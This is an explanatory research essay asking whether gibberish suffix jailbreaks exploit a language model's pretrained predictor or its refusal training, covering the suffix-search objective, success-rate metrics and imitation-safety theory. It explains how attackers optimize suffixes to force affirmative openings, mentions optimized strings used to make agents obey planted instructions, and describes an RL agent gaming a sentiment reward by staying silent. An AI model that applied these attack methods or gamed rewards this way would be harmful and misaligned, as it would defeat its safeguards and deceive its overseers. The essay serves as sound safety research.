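# Do gibberish suffix attacks exploit the pretrained language model or its refusal training?

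## Base models, chat models and optimized suffixes

An optimized suffix is a string of tokens, found by automated search and usually unreadable to a person, that a user adds to the end of a prompt to make a language model produce a chosen output. Researchers know these strings mainly as attacks on chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and the models generally do so when the request is in plain words. If a suffix follows the same request, the model may comply. The best-known demonstration is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which reports a single suffix that made Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, attempt 84% of a set of harmful requests that the search had never used. Most such suffixes contain no argument,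 story or disguise that would explain to a human reader why the model complied.

A gibberish suffix could exploit either the pretrained language model or its refusal training. Developers build a chat model by first training it extensively to predict human-written text, then training it more briefly to act as an assistant that refuses some requests. The suffix may exploit the pretrained model because it resembles nothing in the training text, so the predictions that follow it go wrong in ways that have little to do with refusal. Or it may disable the recently learned refusals while the underlying predictor works normally and produces the sort of answer that people write. The distinction matters for the AI safety claim that a system trained to imitate people stays within some human limit.LLM predictions that nonsense can steer anywhere would be much stronger evidence against that claim than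 refusals that nonsense can remove.

### How a text predictor becomes a chat model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

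Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a quantity called the log loss. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T it is

loss = −[ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1}) ]

With natural logarithms, a token the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Over a very large body of text, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token actually follows each context. A model with only this training is called a base model.

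The log loss does not reward truth, usefulness or good manners. A base model that receives a question may continue with more questions, because many pages list several questions together. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) explain in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that base models follow instructions poorly because internet text includes few pairs of instructions and answers, and that a faithful model of internet text also reproduces its bias, toxicity and profanity. The loss also counts only contexts that occur in the training text, which matters for attacks. A jumble of tokens that never occurs in that text is an off-distribution input. The loss does not directly penalize anything the model would predict after the jumble, so its behavior there depends on how it generalizes from the text it did learn from.

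Developers usually start turning a base model into a chat model with instruction tuning, which continues training on example conversations so that a good answer becomes the likely continuation of a request. Preference training follows. In its most common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative outputs, a second model learns from the comparisons to score outputs, and further training moves the chat model toward high-scoring ones. Refusal training is generally part of both stages. Developers include harmful requests with polite refusals among the example conversations, and reward refusing such requests over complying. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, said in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* that the training changes how the model expresses things but leaves the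 dangerous information in place. That is close to the second explanation of the suffix attacks, though Singh was speaking of alignment training in general.

Chat models also have a format. The application wraps each message in markers that show whose turn it is, and after the user's message it adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. The user controls only the message. Carlini and colleagues point out that this makes an attack harder, because the attacker's tokens can never be the last ones before the reply.

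### What the search optimizes

Write x for the request, s for the suffix, and y₁ … y_k for the tokens of the target text, the output that the attacker wants to make likely. The attacker chooses s to maximize

log p(target text | x, s) = log p(y₁ | x, s) + log p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) + … + log p(y_k | x, s, y₁ … y_{k−1})

The attack's objective is the log loss of the target text with its sign reversed. The attack changes part of the text while the model's parameters stay fixed, which is the reverse of training. It uses gradients to guide a search over tokens. Because this requires access to the model's internals, researchers run the search on models whose parameters are public.

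The formula has no term for refusal or harm. A suffix scores well if it raises the probability of the target text, whether it does so by weakening the tendency to refuse or by pushing the predictor into an odd state in which the target is likely. A successful attack therefore does not by itself show which part of the model failed.

Zou and colleagues optimize the suffix to produce an affirmative opening, which is a few words of agreement followed by a restatement of the request. The harmful answer itself is seldom the target, and they give two reasons. A request has many acceptable answers, so the model might be unlikely to give the particular one the attacker wrote down. An answer to one request is also useless as a target for a suffix meant to work on many. The restatement helps keep the model on the request. If the search targets only an agreeable first word, it can succeed with a suffix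 that changes the subject, for instance by effectively asking for a joke, and the model then tells a joke instead of answering the request.

An affirmative opening tends to bring the rest of the answer with it, and the product rule shows why. The chance of a compliant reply of this kind is

p(opening | x, s) × p(rest of the answer | x, s, opening)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opening has a probability of 1 in 10,000 after a plain harmful request, and that once the model has written the opening, the answer follows with a probability of 0.8. The model will almost never comply. If a suffix raises the first probability to 0.9 without changing the second, the model complies 72% of the time. The second probability is high because people who announce a set of instructions in writing usually go on to give them, and instruction tuning reinforces this pattern. Refusal training acts mostly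 on the first few words of a reply. Zou and colleagues describe the opening as switching the model into a kind of "mode". Carlini and colleagues, who used short toxic phrases as targets, also found that a model that began with harmful text kept producing it without further help from the attacker.

The arithmetic slightly favors the refusal explanation because it shows how a small change at one point could lead the model to give an answer it could already write. It does not show how the suffix causes that change.

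### Three ways to count a success

Published attack success rates use different definitions of success. One requires the model to output the target text exactly. Another counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". A third counts a reply only if a person or another model judges that it contains the harmful content.

A harmless example shows how far they can part. Imagine that a bakery trains its chat model never to reveal its recipe for lemon cake. An attacker searches for a suffix with the target text "Sure, here is the recipe for lemon cake", and the model might reply in any of these ways:

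| Reply | Exact match to target | No refusal phrase | Forbidden content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is the recipe for lemon cake. Only joking, it stays in the family." | yes | yes | no |
| "Lemon trees like full sun and a sheltered wall." | no | yes | no |
| "I'm sorry your last cake sank. Beat four eggs with the sugar, then fold in…" | no | no | yes |
| "Beat four eggs with the sugar, then fold in…" | no | yes | yes |

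The research contains an example of each of these. Carlini and colleagues counted any reply containing a chosen toxic phrase as a success, including one in which the chat model Vicuna produced the insult and immediately added that it was kidding and was programmed to be polite. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent and responded by warning about the dangers. Phrase matching scored this as a successful attack because the warning contained no refusal phrase.

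The error can be large. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same suffix attacks by checking for refusal phrases and by having GPT-4o judge the content. On a very small Qwen model, the success rate was 93.3% by refusal phrases and 62.6% by GPT-4o. On a small Llama model, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9% respectively. Phrase matching can also underestimate success. In one comparison in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), the rate was 72.69% by a judge model and 38.65% by keywords, because a reply can deliver the harmful content and still contain a refusal phrase.

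Judging the content of replies is better in principle, but the judge makes errors of its own. Davis and colleagues tested an improved version of Zou and colleagues' attack on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model and obtained success rates from 6% to 88%, depending on which of three small models judged the replies. Phrase matching gave 78%. Each judge had its own run of the attack, so some of the spread may come from differences between runs, but a gap of 82 points leaves little confidence in any single figure. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, warns that a single automated judge tends to reward replies that merely begin in a compliant way. When Franco required four of five judge models to agree, only 15.5% of the apparent successes of one attack on Claude Opus 4.8 still counted as successes.

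Evaluators can judge jailbreaks well. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six published evaluators with human labels. The best one, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 replies. Mu also separates whether a reply contains harmful content from whether it fulfills the request, since a reply can be abusive without answering the request, or give a dangerous answer in neutral language.

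Exact match, the simplest measure, is in some ways the most useful for telling whether an attack exploits the pretrained model or its refusal training. It needs no judge, and it applies to base models as well as chat models. Absence of refusal means little for a base model, which has had no refusal training to overcome.

### From weak attacks to working ones

Automated search for strings that make language models produce harmful output predates chat assistants. Science News describes a 2019 string that triggered racist output from GPT-2, a base model. Chat models at first looked much more resistant. Carlini and colleagues tested two existing search methods, trying to make models output one to three toxic tokens at the end of an otherwise innocent conversation. When the search's tokens were placed after the user's question, the stronger method succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA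 without alignment training, and 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to be a harmless assistant.

Those figures don't prove that alignment training worked, because a modest change in the attacker's position could matter as much as the training did. When the tokens came before the question, the rate on LLaMA fell to 2%, no better than the 6% on Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues also suspected that the searches themselves were weak, and devised a test for them. They used brute force to find contexts that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely next token, so each test case had a known solution. For instance, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but an earlier opening bracket can make a closing bracket the likely continuation. The stronger search method solved 11.1% of the cases and the weaker one 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they reached only 30.6% and 9.5%.

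So the searches were missing inputs that existed, and their failure on Vicuna did not show that Vicuna was robust. Results with images also suggested that the search methods were at fault. Optimized images made every image-reading chat model in the study produce the target text. Gradient methods work far better on images because pixels can change in tiny steps, while text tokens are discrete. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search might do the same to text-only models.

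Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture within weeks, using two tasks. In the first, called harmful strings, the model has to output a particular harmful sentence word for word. Their search achieved this for 88% of the sentences on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for the best earlier method. In the second, called harmful behaviors, any reasonable attempt to carry out the request counts. They optimized one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others, where it succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama-2. The earlier method also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama-2, so the stronger search helped mainly on the model that was harder to break. The suffixes also worked on some commercial models that weren't used in the search, though less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 and rarely on Claude 2.

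If a suffix only removes the refusal and the model then answers in its own words, we would expect it to succeed on harmful behaviors. Harmful strings require more, because even a model with no refusal training would have little reason to produce one particular sentence. A suffix that achieves this has done more than remove a refusal. However, that experiment included only chat models, and their training discouraged the target sentences, so the result doesn't rule out either the pretrained model or its refusal training as what the suffix exploits.

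### Suffixes against newer models

Science News reported that the strings Zou and colleagues published soon stopped working on the major chatbots, after developers updated the chatbots. The method for finding such strings has had mixed results, even on one old model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published success rates for the 2023 attack on Llama-2-7B, which range from 23.7% to 88%. It attributes the spread mostly to chance in the search, and adds that developers have probably trained newer models to resist well-known attacks of this kind.

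Attacks on newer models mostly succeed less often. Tan and colleagues reached 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with a small computing budget that would have handicapped the search. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used optimized strings for a different purpose, to make an AI agent obey instructions planted in an email or document. The strings succeeded in 24.1% of attempts on the small open model Qwen3-4B, compared with 45.2% for readable attacks written by another language model. Strings optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defenses against gradient methods, reinforcement learning, other automated searches and human attackers. They called gradient-based text attacks "still unreliable" and noted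 that skilled people routinely do better by trial and error.

This doesn't mean that chat models are safe from jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse did rise fortyfold between two models released six months apart. These findings cover all kinds of jailbreaks, so they provide little evidence about unreadable suffixes in particular.

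Low success rates for suffixes on new models are also suspect, as Carlini and colleagues thought the low rates of 2023 were, because a search can fail even when a working suffix exists. The searches are still improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents redesigned the search algorithm and raised its success rate from under 50% to as much as 80% against an open safety classifier, a model that labels requests as safe or unsafe and does not chat.

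## Theory: what an imitation bound promises and what each explanation predicts

Arguments that imitation is safe rely on the idea that people's behavior limits a model's behavior. Writers have at least three different limits in mind, and a suffix attack can break one without breaking the others.

### Three imitation bounds

The capability bound is the claim that a system trained to imitate people produces nothing beyond what people could produce. A model within this bound might write a sound proof or a vicious insult, but it would not design a machine that no engineer could.

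Under the range bound, every output is something a person might write in some situation. A person could type a cake recipe with every noun replaced by "Tuesday", but hardly anyone would, so a model that did this would satisfy the capability bound but not the range bound.

The context-by-context bound is stricter about timing. It holds that in each context the model's outputs have the same distribution as those of the person it imitates:

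p_model(y | c) ≈ p_human(y | c), for every context c and output y

Harmful compliance usually breaches at most this last, context-by-context bound, since people do write insults and dangerous instructions. Whether it does depends on whom the model should imitate. A base model imitates everyone who contributed to its training text, including people who would answer a harmful request. A chat model should behave like a conscientious assistant, who would not give dangerous instructions just because the request ended in gibberish.

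Exact-match attacks cannot breach the capability bound, because the attacker already had the text. They are strong evidence against the context-by-context bound, because people do not answer a jumble of characters with one sentence that a stranger chose in advance. A suffix would breach the range bound only if it made the model produce text that nobody supplied and no person would have written, and the capability bound only if no person could have written that text.

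### The argument that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell from a person. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't do this.

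This argument depends on the capability and range bounds, at least for large-scale conduct. It does not depend on the full context-by-context bound, so a model that insulted its users or told them how to pick locks would not be a counterexample.

Most of the paper answers six arguments for the opposite conclusion, the majority of which involve some part of the imitator taking over its behavior. One comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. He argued that a system able to simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must be able to do such planning itself. Cohen and Hutter consider the further step that this planning would lead to seizing control. They reply that people plan in a limited and rather lazy way, so predicting them does not require a planner that would use every resource in reach. They also point out that a plan has no effect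 until something carries it out. If the imitator works out a plan to predict a person's next email, the plan affects only the prediction.

Another argument is that an agent hidden inside the imitator might behave well during training to protect itself, then pursue its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training such an agent would do nothing useful except approve the work of whatever part does the imitating. A fixed "yes" would work just as well, so training should gradually remove the agent. They are less confident in this reply than in their others because it depends on how the network is built.

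The case closest to a suffix attack is a prompt deliberately written as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, which the model might continue by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the model would be imitating a human author, who does not know how to take over the world and so cannot put a working plan in the story. This answer is good if the model continues an unusual prompt as a person would, but suffix attacks give reason to doubt that it does. None of the six arguments involves an attacker who searches for inputs on which the imitation fails.

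The argument also applies only to imitation. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible, and consider advanced agents of this kind a serious extinction risk. Chat models go through both kinds of training, so the argument would not settle how safe they are even if it succeeded completely.

### Yudkowsky's objection: prediction is a different task

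Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that a model trained on human text is not limited to human ability. Its main example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it, which is far harder. Researchers learn the results in their papers by running experiments, but a model has to predict those results from the preceding text. A writer may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Predicting which mistake someone will make also takes more skill than making it. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

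The prime number example also shows that the three bounds do not nest neatly. Given a new product in the same format, a model that met the context-by-context bound perfectly would supply the right factors, because the page's author would have written them next. For large enough primes, no person could do this from the same prompt, so imitating text perfectly can require more than human ability.

Critics accept part of this argument. A reviewer on the post's page says it conflates two pairs of claims. The reviewer objects that a model trained on prediction is not necessarily best understood as a predictor. The reviewer also argues that a task can exceed human ability without being "harder than being an actual human", because people also face problems they cannot fully solve. According to the reviewer, Yudkowsky's own comments defend only the narrower claim that human ability is not enough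 to solve the task, which the reviewer accepts. Other readers defend the post by saying it was only meant to show that text prediction keeps rewarding improvement past the human level.

A limited model also doesn't learn everything its loss would reward. For example, a loss for predicting coin tosses would reward clairvoyance, but nobody expects training to produce it. Models may also get much of their practical ability from copying the steps of human reasoning. If so, their ability depends on how people think, even though the loss doesn't cap performance at human level.

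These replies do not refute Yudkowsky's narrower claim, which is enough to show that training on human text does not guarantee the capability bound. But that claim concerns a model that predicts too well, whereas a gibberish suffix raises the possibility that the model predicts badly on inputs that training rarely covered.

### Why a low average error does not stop a search

Training measures a model's error on average, over contexts as often as they occur in the training text. The standard measure of error in one context is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For the next token y after context c it is

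d(c) = Σ human(y | c) × log [ human(y | c) / model(y | c) ], summed over all tokens y

The average log loss per token equals the average divergence d(c) plus a constant that reflects how unpredictable people are, so lowering the loss lowers the average divergence.

Suppose training brings the average down to e. Take any set A of contexts whose total probability is p. Since d(c) is never negative, the contexts in A cannot contribute more than e to the average:

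p × (average of d over A) ≤ e

average of d over A ≤ e / p

If e is 0.01, which is a very close fit, and p is 10⁻¹², the guarantee allows an average divergence in A as high as 10¹⁰. A model that gave each of 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most log 32,000, or about 10.4, which is about a billion times smaller. The guarantee becomes useless once p drops below about one in a thousand, because e / p then exceeds 10.4.

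No derivation can improve the result without further assumptions, because a model that matches people perfectly outside A and has a divergence of e / p inside it would have an average divergence of exactly e.

Suffixes fit easily into such a set. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form 32,000²⁰ strings, or about 10⁹⁰. A training text of ten trillion tokens contains at most ten trillion of these strings, or about one in 10⁷⁷. Almost all the rest are gibberish, and together they may have negligible probability under the distribution that training averages over. An attacker can search directly for the string that works best rather than sampling from that distribution.

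The average also rises very little when the model gives a small probability to a token that people never write. If that probability is 1% in some context, the divergence there is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. So a model can have a very low error in a context and still do things there that no person would do.

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) uses the same division for a different purpose. It bounds a pretrained model's error on harmful prompts by adding a term for limited data to the model's average error, then dividing the sum by the share of prompts that are harmful. If harmful prompts are reasonably common, the bound is informative and implies that a well-trained base model will reproduce the harmful material it learned from. Gibberish prompts are so rare that the bound places no useful limit on the model's error on them.

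Even the average can mislead when no available model matches people exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that the model with the lowest log loss can then be arbitrarily many times further from the demonstrator than the best available model, however much data is used. This holds unless there is a limit on how far the models' probabilities can differ from the demonstrator's.

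All of this shows what behavior training permits, which may be much worse than the behavior it produces. A network that has learned to ignore typing errors and stray characters in ordinary text might also ignore most gibberish. The loss doesn't guarantee this, so we need experiments to find out whether base models behave sensibly after an optimized suffix.

### An imitator that asks for help

A different design could give a guarantee that covers strange inputs. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that keeps learning while it acts and can hand any decision to the demonstrator, the person it imitates.

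The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the action well. To choose an action, the imitator keeps only the leading hypotheses, those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all the hypotheses ranked at or above them. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it. If the leading hypotheses assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

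Suppose two hypotheses remain and there are two possible actions. One hypothesis gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it takes the first 20% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 50%.

The central assumption is that the true description of the demonstrator is on the list. If its prior weight is w, it stays among the leading hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the imitator never gives an action it takes itself a higher probability than the demonstrator would, because it uses the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives that action. It therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

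Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that requests for help become rare. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite. Their theorem on preserving unlikeliness shows that any bad event is unlikely with the imitator acting if it would be unlikely enough with the demonstrator always in charge. However, the bound on the event's probability falls only slowly as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator.

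These bounds are extremely loose, and in a toy example the method did far better than they guarantee. The imitator takes over restaurant recommendations for a travel agency with three fussy clients, starting from about half a million hypotheses. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, the theorem's bound on the sum of θ³ is about 10⁵⁰, which is too large to rule out anything over 32,768 steps.

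If this imitator receives a harmful request followed by gibberish, hypotheses that agree on all the ordinary requests it has seen may disagree. One may predict that the demonstrator ignores the gibberish and refuses, another that the demonstrator asks what it means, and a third that the demonstrator complies. Every response then has a low minimum probability across the hypotheses, so the imitator probably asks the demonstrator, who reads the message and refuses. If the leading hypotheses all predict a refusal, the imitator refuses without asking. The suffix fails in both cases, as long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones.

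If no hypothesis on the list is exactly right, the leading ones may share a mistake that an attacker could find by searching. The theorem about bad events also assumes that the environment does not react to whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action. An attacker with access to the imitator's internals, as in the suffix attacks on open models, could violate that assumption. The simpler guarantee, that the imitator never gives its own actions more probability than the demonstrator would, does not depend on this assumption.

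Ordinary language models do not have the option to ask. Their probabilities always add up to one, so they must produce some next token after every string, however little evidence their training provides about what comes next.

### Staying close to an imitator in novel situations

As a safety constraint, developers often penalize a model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from the base model, measured by KL divergence. They hope this will keep its behavior recognizably human. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this fails in novel situations when the base model is only a learned approximation of people.

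One difficulty is that a final model can be close in KL divergence to an imitator, and the imitator close to the people it imitates, without the final model being close to those people. Suppose the people never do X, and the imitator and the final model are identical and do X with a probability of 0.5%. The divergence from the people to the imitator is only about 0.005, but the divergence from the final model to the people is infinite because the model sometimes does what they never do.

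Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, one that considers every computable hypothesis about people and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis that describes people well and any simple event that has never happened, there is a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event happens and afterward predicts behavior that earns nearly the highest possible reward. If the second hypothesis's program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^−Δ times the first's. Data from before the event can't lower that ratio, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until then.

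Suppose, for illustration, that Δ is 20 bits, so the twin has about a millionth of the original's weight. An imitator acting alone would seldom follow the twin. A reinforcement learning agent that benefits from the behavior can follow it every time, with a one-time increase of about 14 nats in KL divergence. More training data barely helps, because there are always simple events that have not yet happened, and the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

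Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an open base model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing as well, and an empty reply earned a middling reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent afterward added little. A divergence of 10 corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations goes like this. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching above that of the agent with the larger limit in 88.7% of comparisons.

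A gibberish suffix also creates a situation without precedent, so the theorem supports the general point that data about ordinary contexts does not settle behavior in new ones. But it does not predict the attacks, because it assumes an agent that exploits the imitator's small uncertainty, and a suffix attack changes only the input. An ideal Bayesian imitator would also have little reason to treat one random string differently from another. Specifying a particular string of 20 random tokens takes about 300 bits, so a twin that departs from human behavior after that string has a relative weight of about 2⁻³⁰⁰. If a real model behaves normally after most gibberish and oddly after one optimized string, the cause is probably how that network generalizes.

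Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose replacing the usual base model with the imitator that asks for help. This imitator never overstates the probability of an action, so a policy that stays close to it is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator at the scale of a language model.

### What Wolf and colleagues proved

People often cite another theorem as proof that jailbreaks are unavoidable. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from a score for each sentence between −1, for very bad behavior of some kind, and +1, for very good. They assume that the model's distribution over whole texts is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

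P = α P_bad + (1 − α) P_good

Here α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt, which can be tiny but must be more than zero. The theorem also assumes that the bad part's average score is at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt, and that the bad part stays distinguishable from the good part. Specifically, when text is generated from the bad part, the expected KL divergence between the two parts on each new sentence must be more than β, however much text came before.

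Given these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt need be no longer than

(1/β) × ( log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4 ) sentences

The proof builds the prompt from sentences that the bad part would write. On average, each sentence multiplies the odds in favor of the bad part by at least e^β, so a few sentences can overcome a very small starting weight. Based on experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest that log 1/α may be between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. If log 1/α is 20, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough.

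If its assumptions about the mixture hold, the theorem guarantees that some prompt can bring a model's average score close to γ, which could be a mild −0.2. Many accounts overstate this and say that if a model has any chance of doing something, some prompt can bring that chance as close to 100% as the attacker likes. A model that ignored its prompt and misbehaved in one sentence out of every million is a counterexample, because no prompt could change its chance of misbehaving. A commenter on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a forum post, gave the overstated version and withdrew it after rereading the paper. The paper's abstract makes this misreading easy, because it refers to any behavior with a finite probability and mentions the conditions only in the phrase "within the limits of this framework".

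Another commenter objects that the existence of a harmful input does not show that defense is hopeless. A password opens a protected system, but the system is still secure if finding the password takes too much work. The objection is fair in general but has limited force here, because the prompts in the theorem are short and Wolf and colleagues describe how to make them. They fine-tuned a copy of a Llama 2 chat model to behave badly, used it as a stand-in for the bad part, and fed its sentences to the original model, whose behavior deteriorated within a few sentences.

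Those prompts were readable text in the voice of a badly behaved speaker, which is close to the idea that a model simulates different personas. A prompt shifts the mixture toward the bad part if it is much more probable under the bad part than under the good part, even if its probability is tiny under both. Gibberish could meet that condition, but the theorem doesn't imply that any does.

Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large for the chat model as for a model with pretraining only. They conjecture from this that preference training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. If they are right, refusal training itself creates some of the weakness that attackers use.

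### Three explanations and their predictions

The theory leaves room for both a malfunctioning predictor and a failure of refusal, and it adds a third possibility.

The average-error derivation allows the predictor to malfunction on an off-distribution input such as a suffix. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) likewise argue more generally in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, it could do anything off-distribution.

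Refusal training may instead fail to generalize to requests with a gibberish suffix, because they are too unlike the examples from which the model learned to refuse. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* explains jailbreaks in general this way. It argues that models understand that helping someone make a nerve agent is wrong, but that they learned narrower rules, which produce refusals only on inputs like those in safety training. Its evidence is mostly readable tricks, such as translating the request or putting it in the past tense, so it supports this explanation of gibberish suffixes only by analogy.

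Su and colleagues formalize this explanation. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know, and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker may change only the query. They note that people can understand a question about James Bond followed by a junk string, and they assume that a language model can too. They also assume that harmful answers remain among the model's possible outputs after safety training. From these assumptions they prove that jailbreaks still exist after safety training. Jailbreaks therefore don't require a malfunctioning predictor, but the proof assumes, rather than shows, that real predictors work properly on gibberish.

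Lastly, the predictor may be continuing strange text correctly. Hubinger and colleagues describe a prompt as evidence about the world, from which the model infers what sort of document would contain these tokens and predicts the rest. Garbled passages appear in damaged files, spam, computer logs and, since 2023, web pages about jailbreaks. If an answer usually follows when a document contains a harmful request and then junk, a good predictor should supply one. Whether this explanation holds depends largely on whether the suffix contains real information about the target text, such as a related word or a fragment of formatting.

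The explanations make different predictions, but more than one can be true. A base model might correctly treat a suffix as a sign of a carelessly filtered web page, while refusal training never taught the chat model to refuse in such a context. A suffix might also disrupt the predictor just enough to produce an agreeable opening, after which the model writes an ordinary answer. Different suffixes may work in different ways. The table shows what we should expect if each explanation were the only correct one. It refers to the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations whose strength correlates with refusal.

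| Test | Predictor malfunctions | Refusal fails to generalize | Predictor correctly continues strange text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing a chosen text from a base model | Works even if the suffix has no connection with the text | Rarely works, since there is no refusal to remove | Works if such a text would plausibly follow the suffix in a real document |
| Forcing a harmless but unlikely text from a chat model | About as easy as forcing a harmful one | Much harder than getting the model to comply with a request | Easy only if the suffix hints at the text |
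| What the model writes after the forced opening | Often incoherent or off the subject | An ordinary, coherent answer | Coherent text that suits the kind of document |
| Changing only the safety training | Little effect on the attack | Large effect | Little effect, unless the training includes similar strange text |
| Using the suffix on a different model | Usually fails, because each network has its own faults | Works best between models with similar refusal training | Works between models that learned from similar text |
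| Measurements inside the model | Widespread disruption | A weaker refusal direction, with little else changed | Normal processing of an unusual document |
| Imitation bound at risk | Context-by-context, and perhaps range | None for the base model; the chat model departs from the assistant it should imitate | None for the base model |

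## Experiments on base models

Base models have no refusal training for a gibberish string to disable. This makes them the most direct test of whether such strings exploit the pretrained language model, provided we also check whether a string is related to the text it produces.

Base models often answer harmful requests without any attack, so getting a harmful answer by attacking one proves little. The useful experiments test whether an attack can force particular content, a specific sentence or a specific token.

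### A six-token trigger for GPT-2

The string that Science News described came from Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They searched for a short sequence of tokens that would make the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, write racist text whatever the user typed next. They used many target texts instead of one exact output, because a good language model continues the user's words grammatically and no single sentence can follow every input. At first they used racist tweets as targets and other tweets as the user's words, but thirty handwritten racist statements with no user text gave similar results.

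The search returned six tokens that make no sense together, the last of which names a racial group. Wallace and colleagues generated 100 outputs and labeled them by hand. They judged 98% to be about race or offensive, and 63% to contain an explicitly racist statement. The group's name alone led to explicit racism in only 2 of 100 outputs, so the other tokens mattered. The same six tokens also worked on a GPT-2 three times as large, which the search had not used. That model's outputs were more fluent, and 58% were explicitly racist.

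In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) found that this trigger produced racist outputs less often as they deleted words from the left. They then tried its four words in all 24 orders, and only six produced coherent racist text. Five of those six ended with the group's name. When they replaced that name with other ethnic groups or nationalities, the model insulted those groups instead, but only 5 of 100 random English words in the same position led to offensive output. The researchers tested only one trigger and judged the outputs by reading them.

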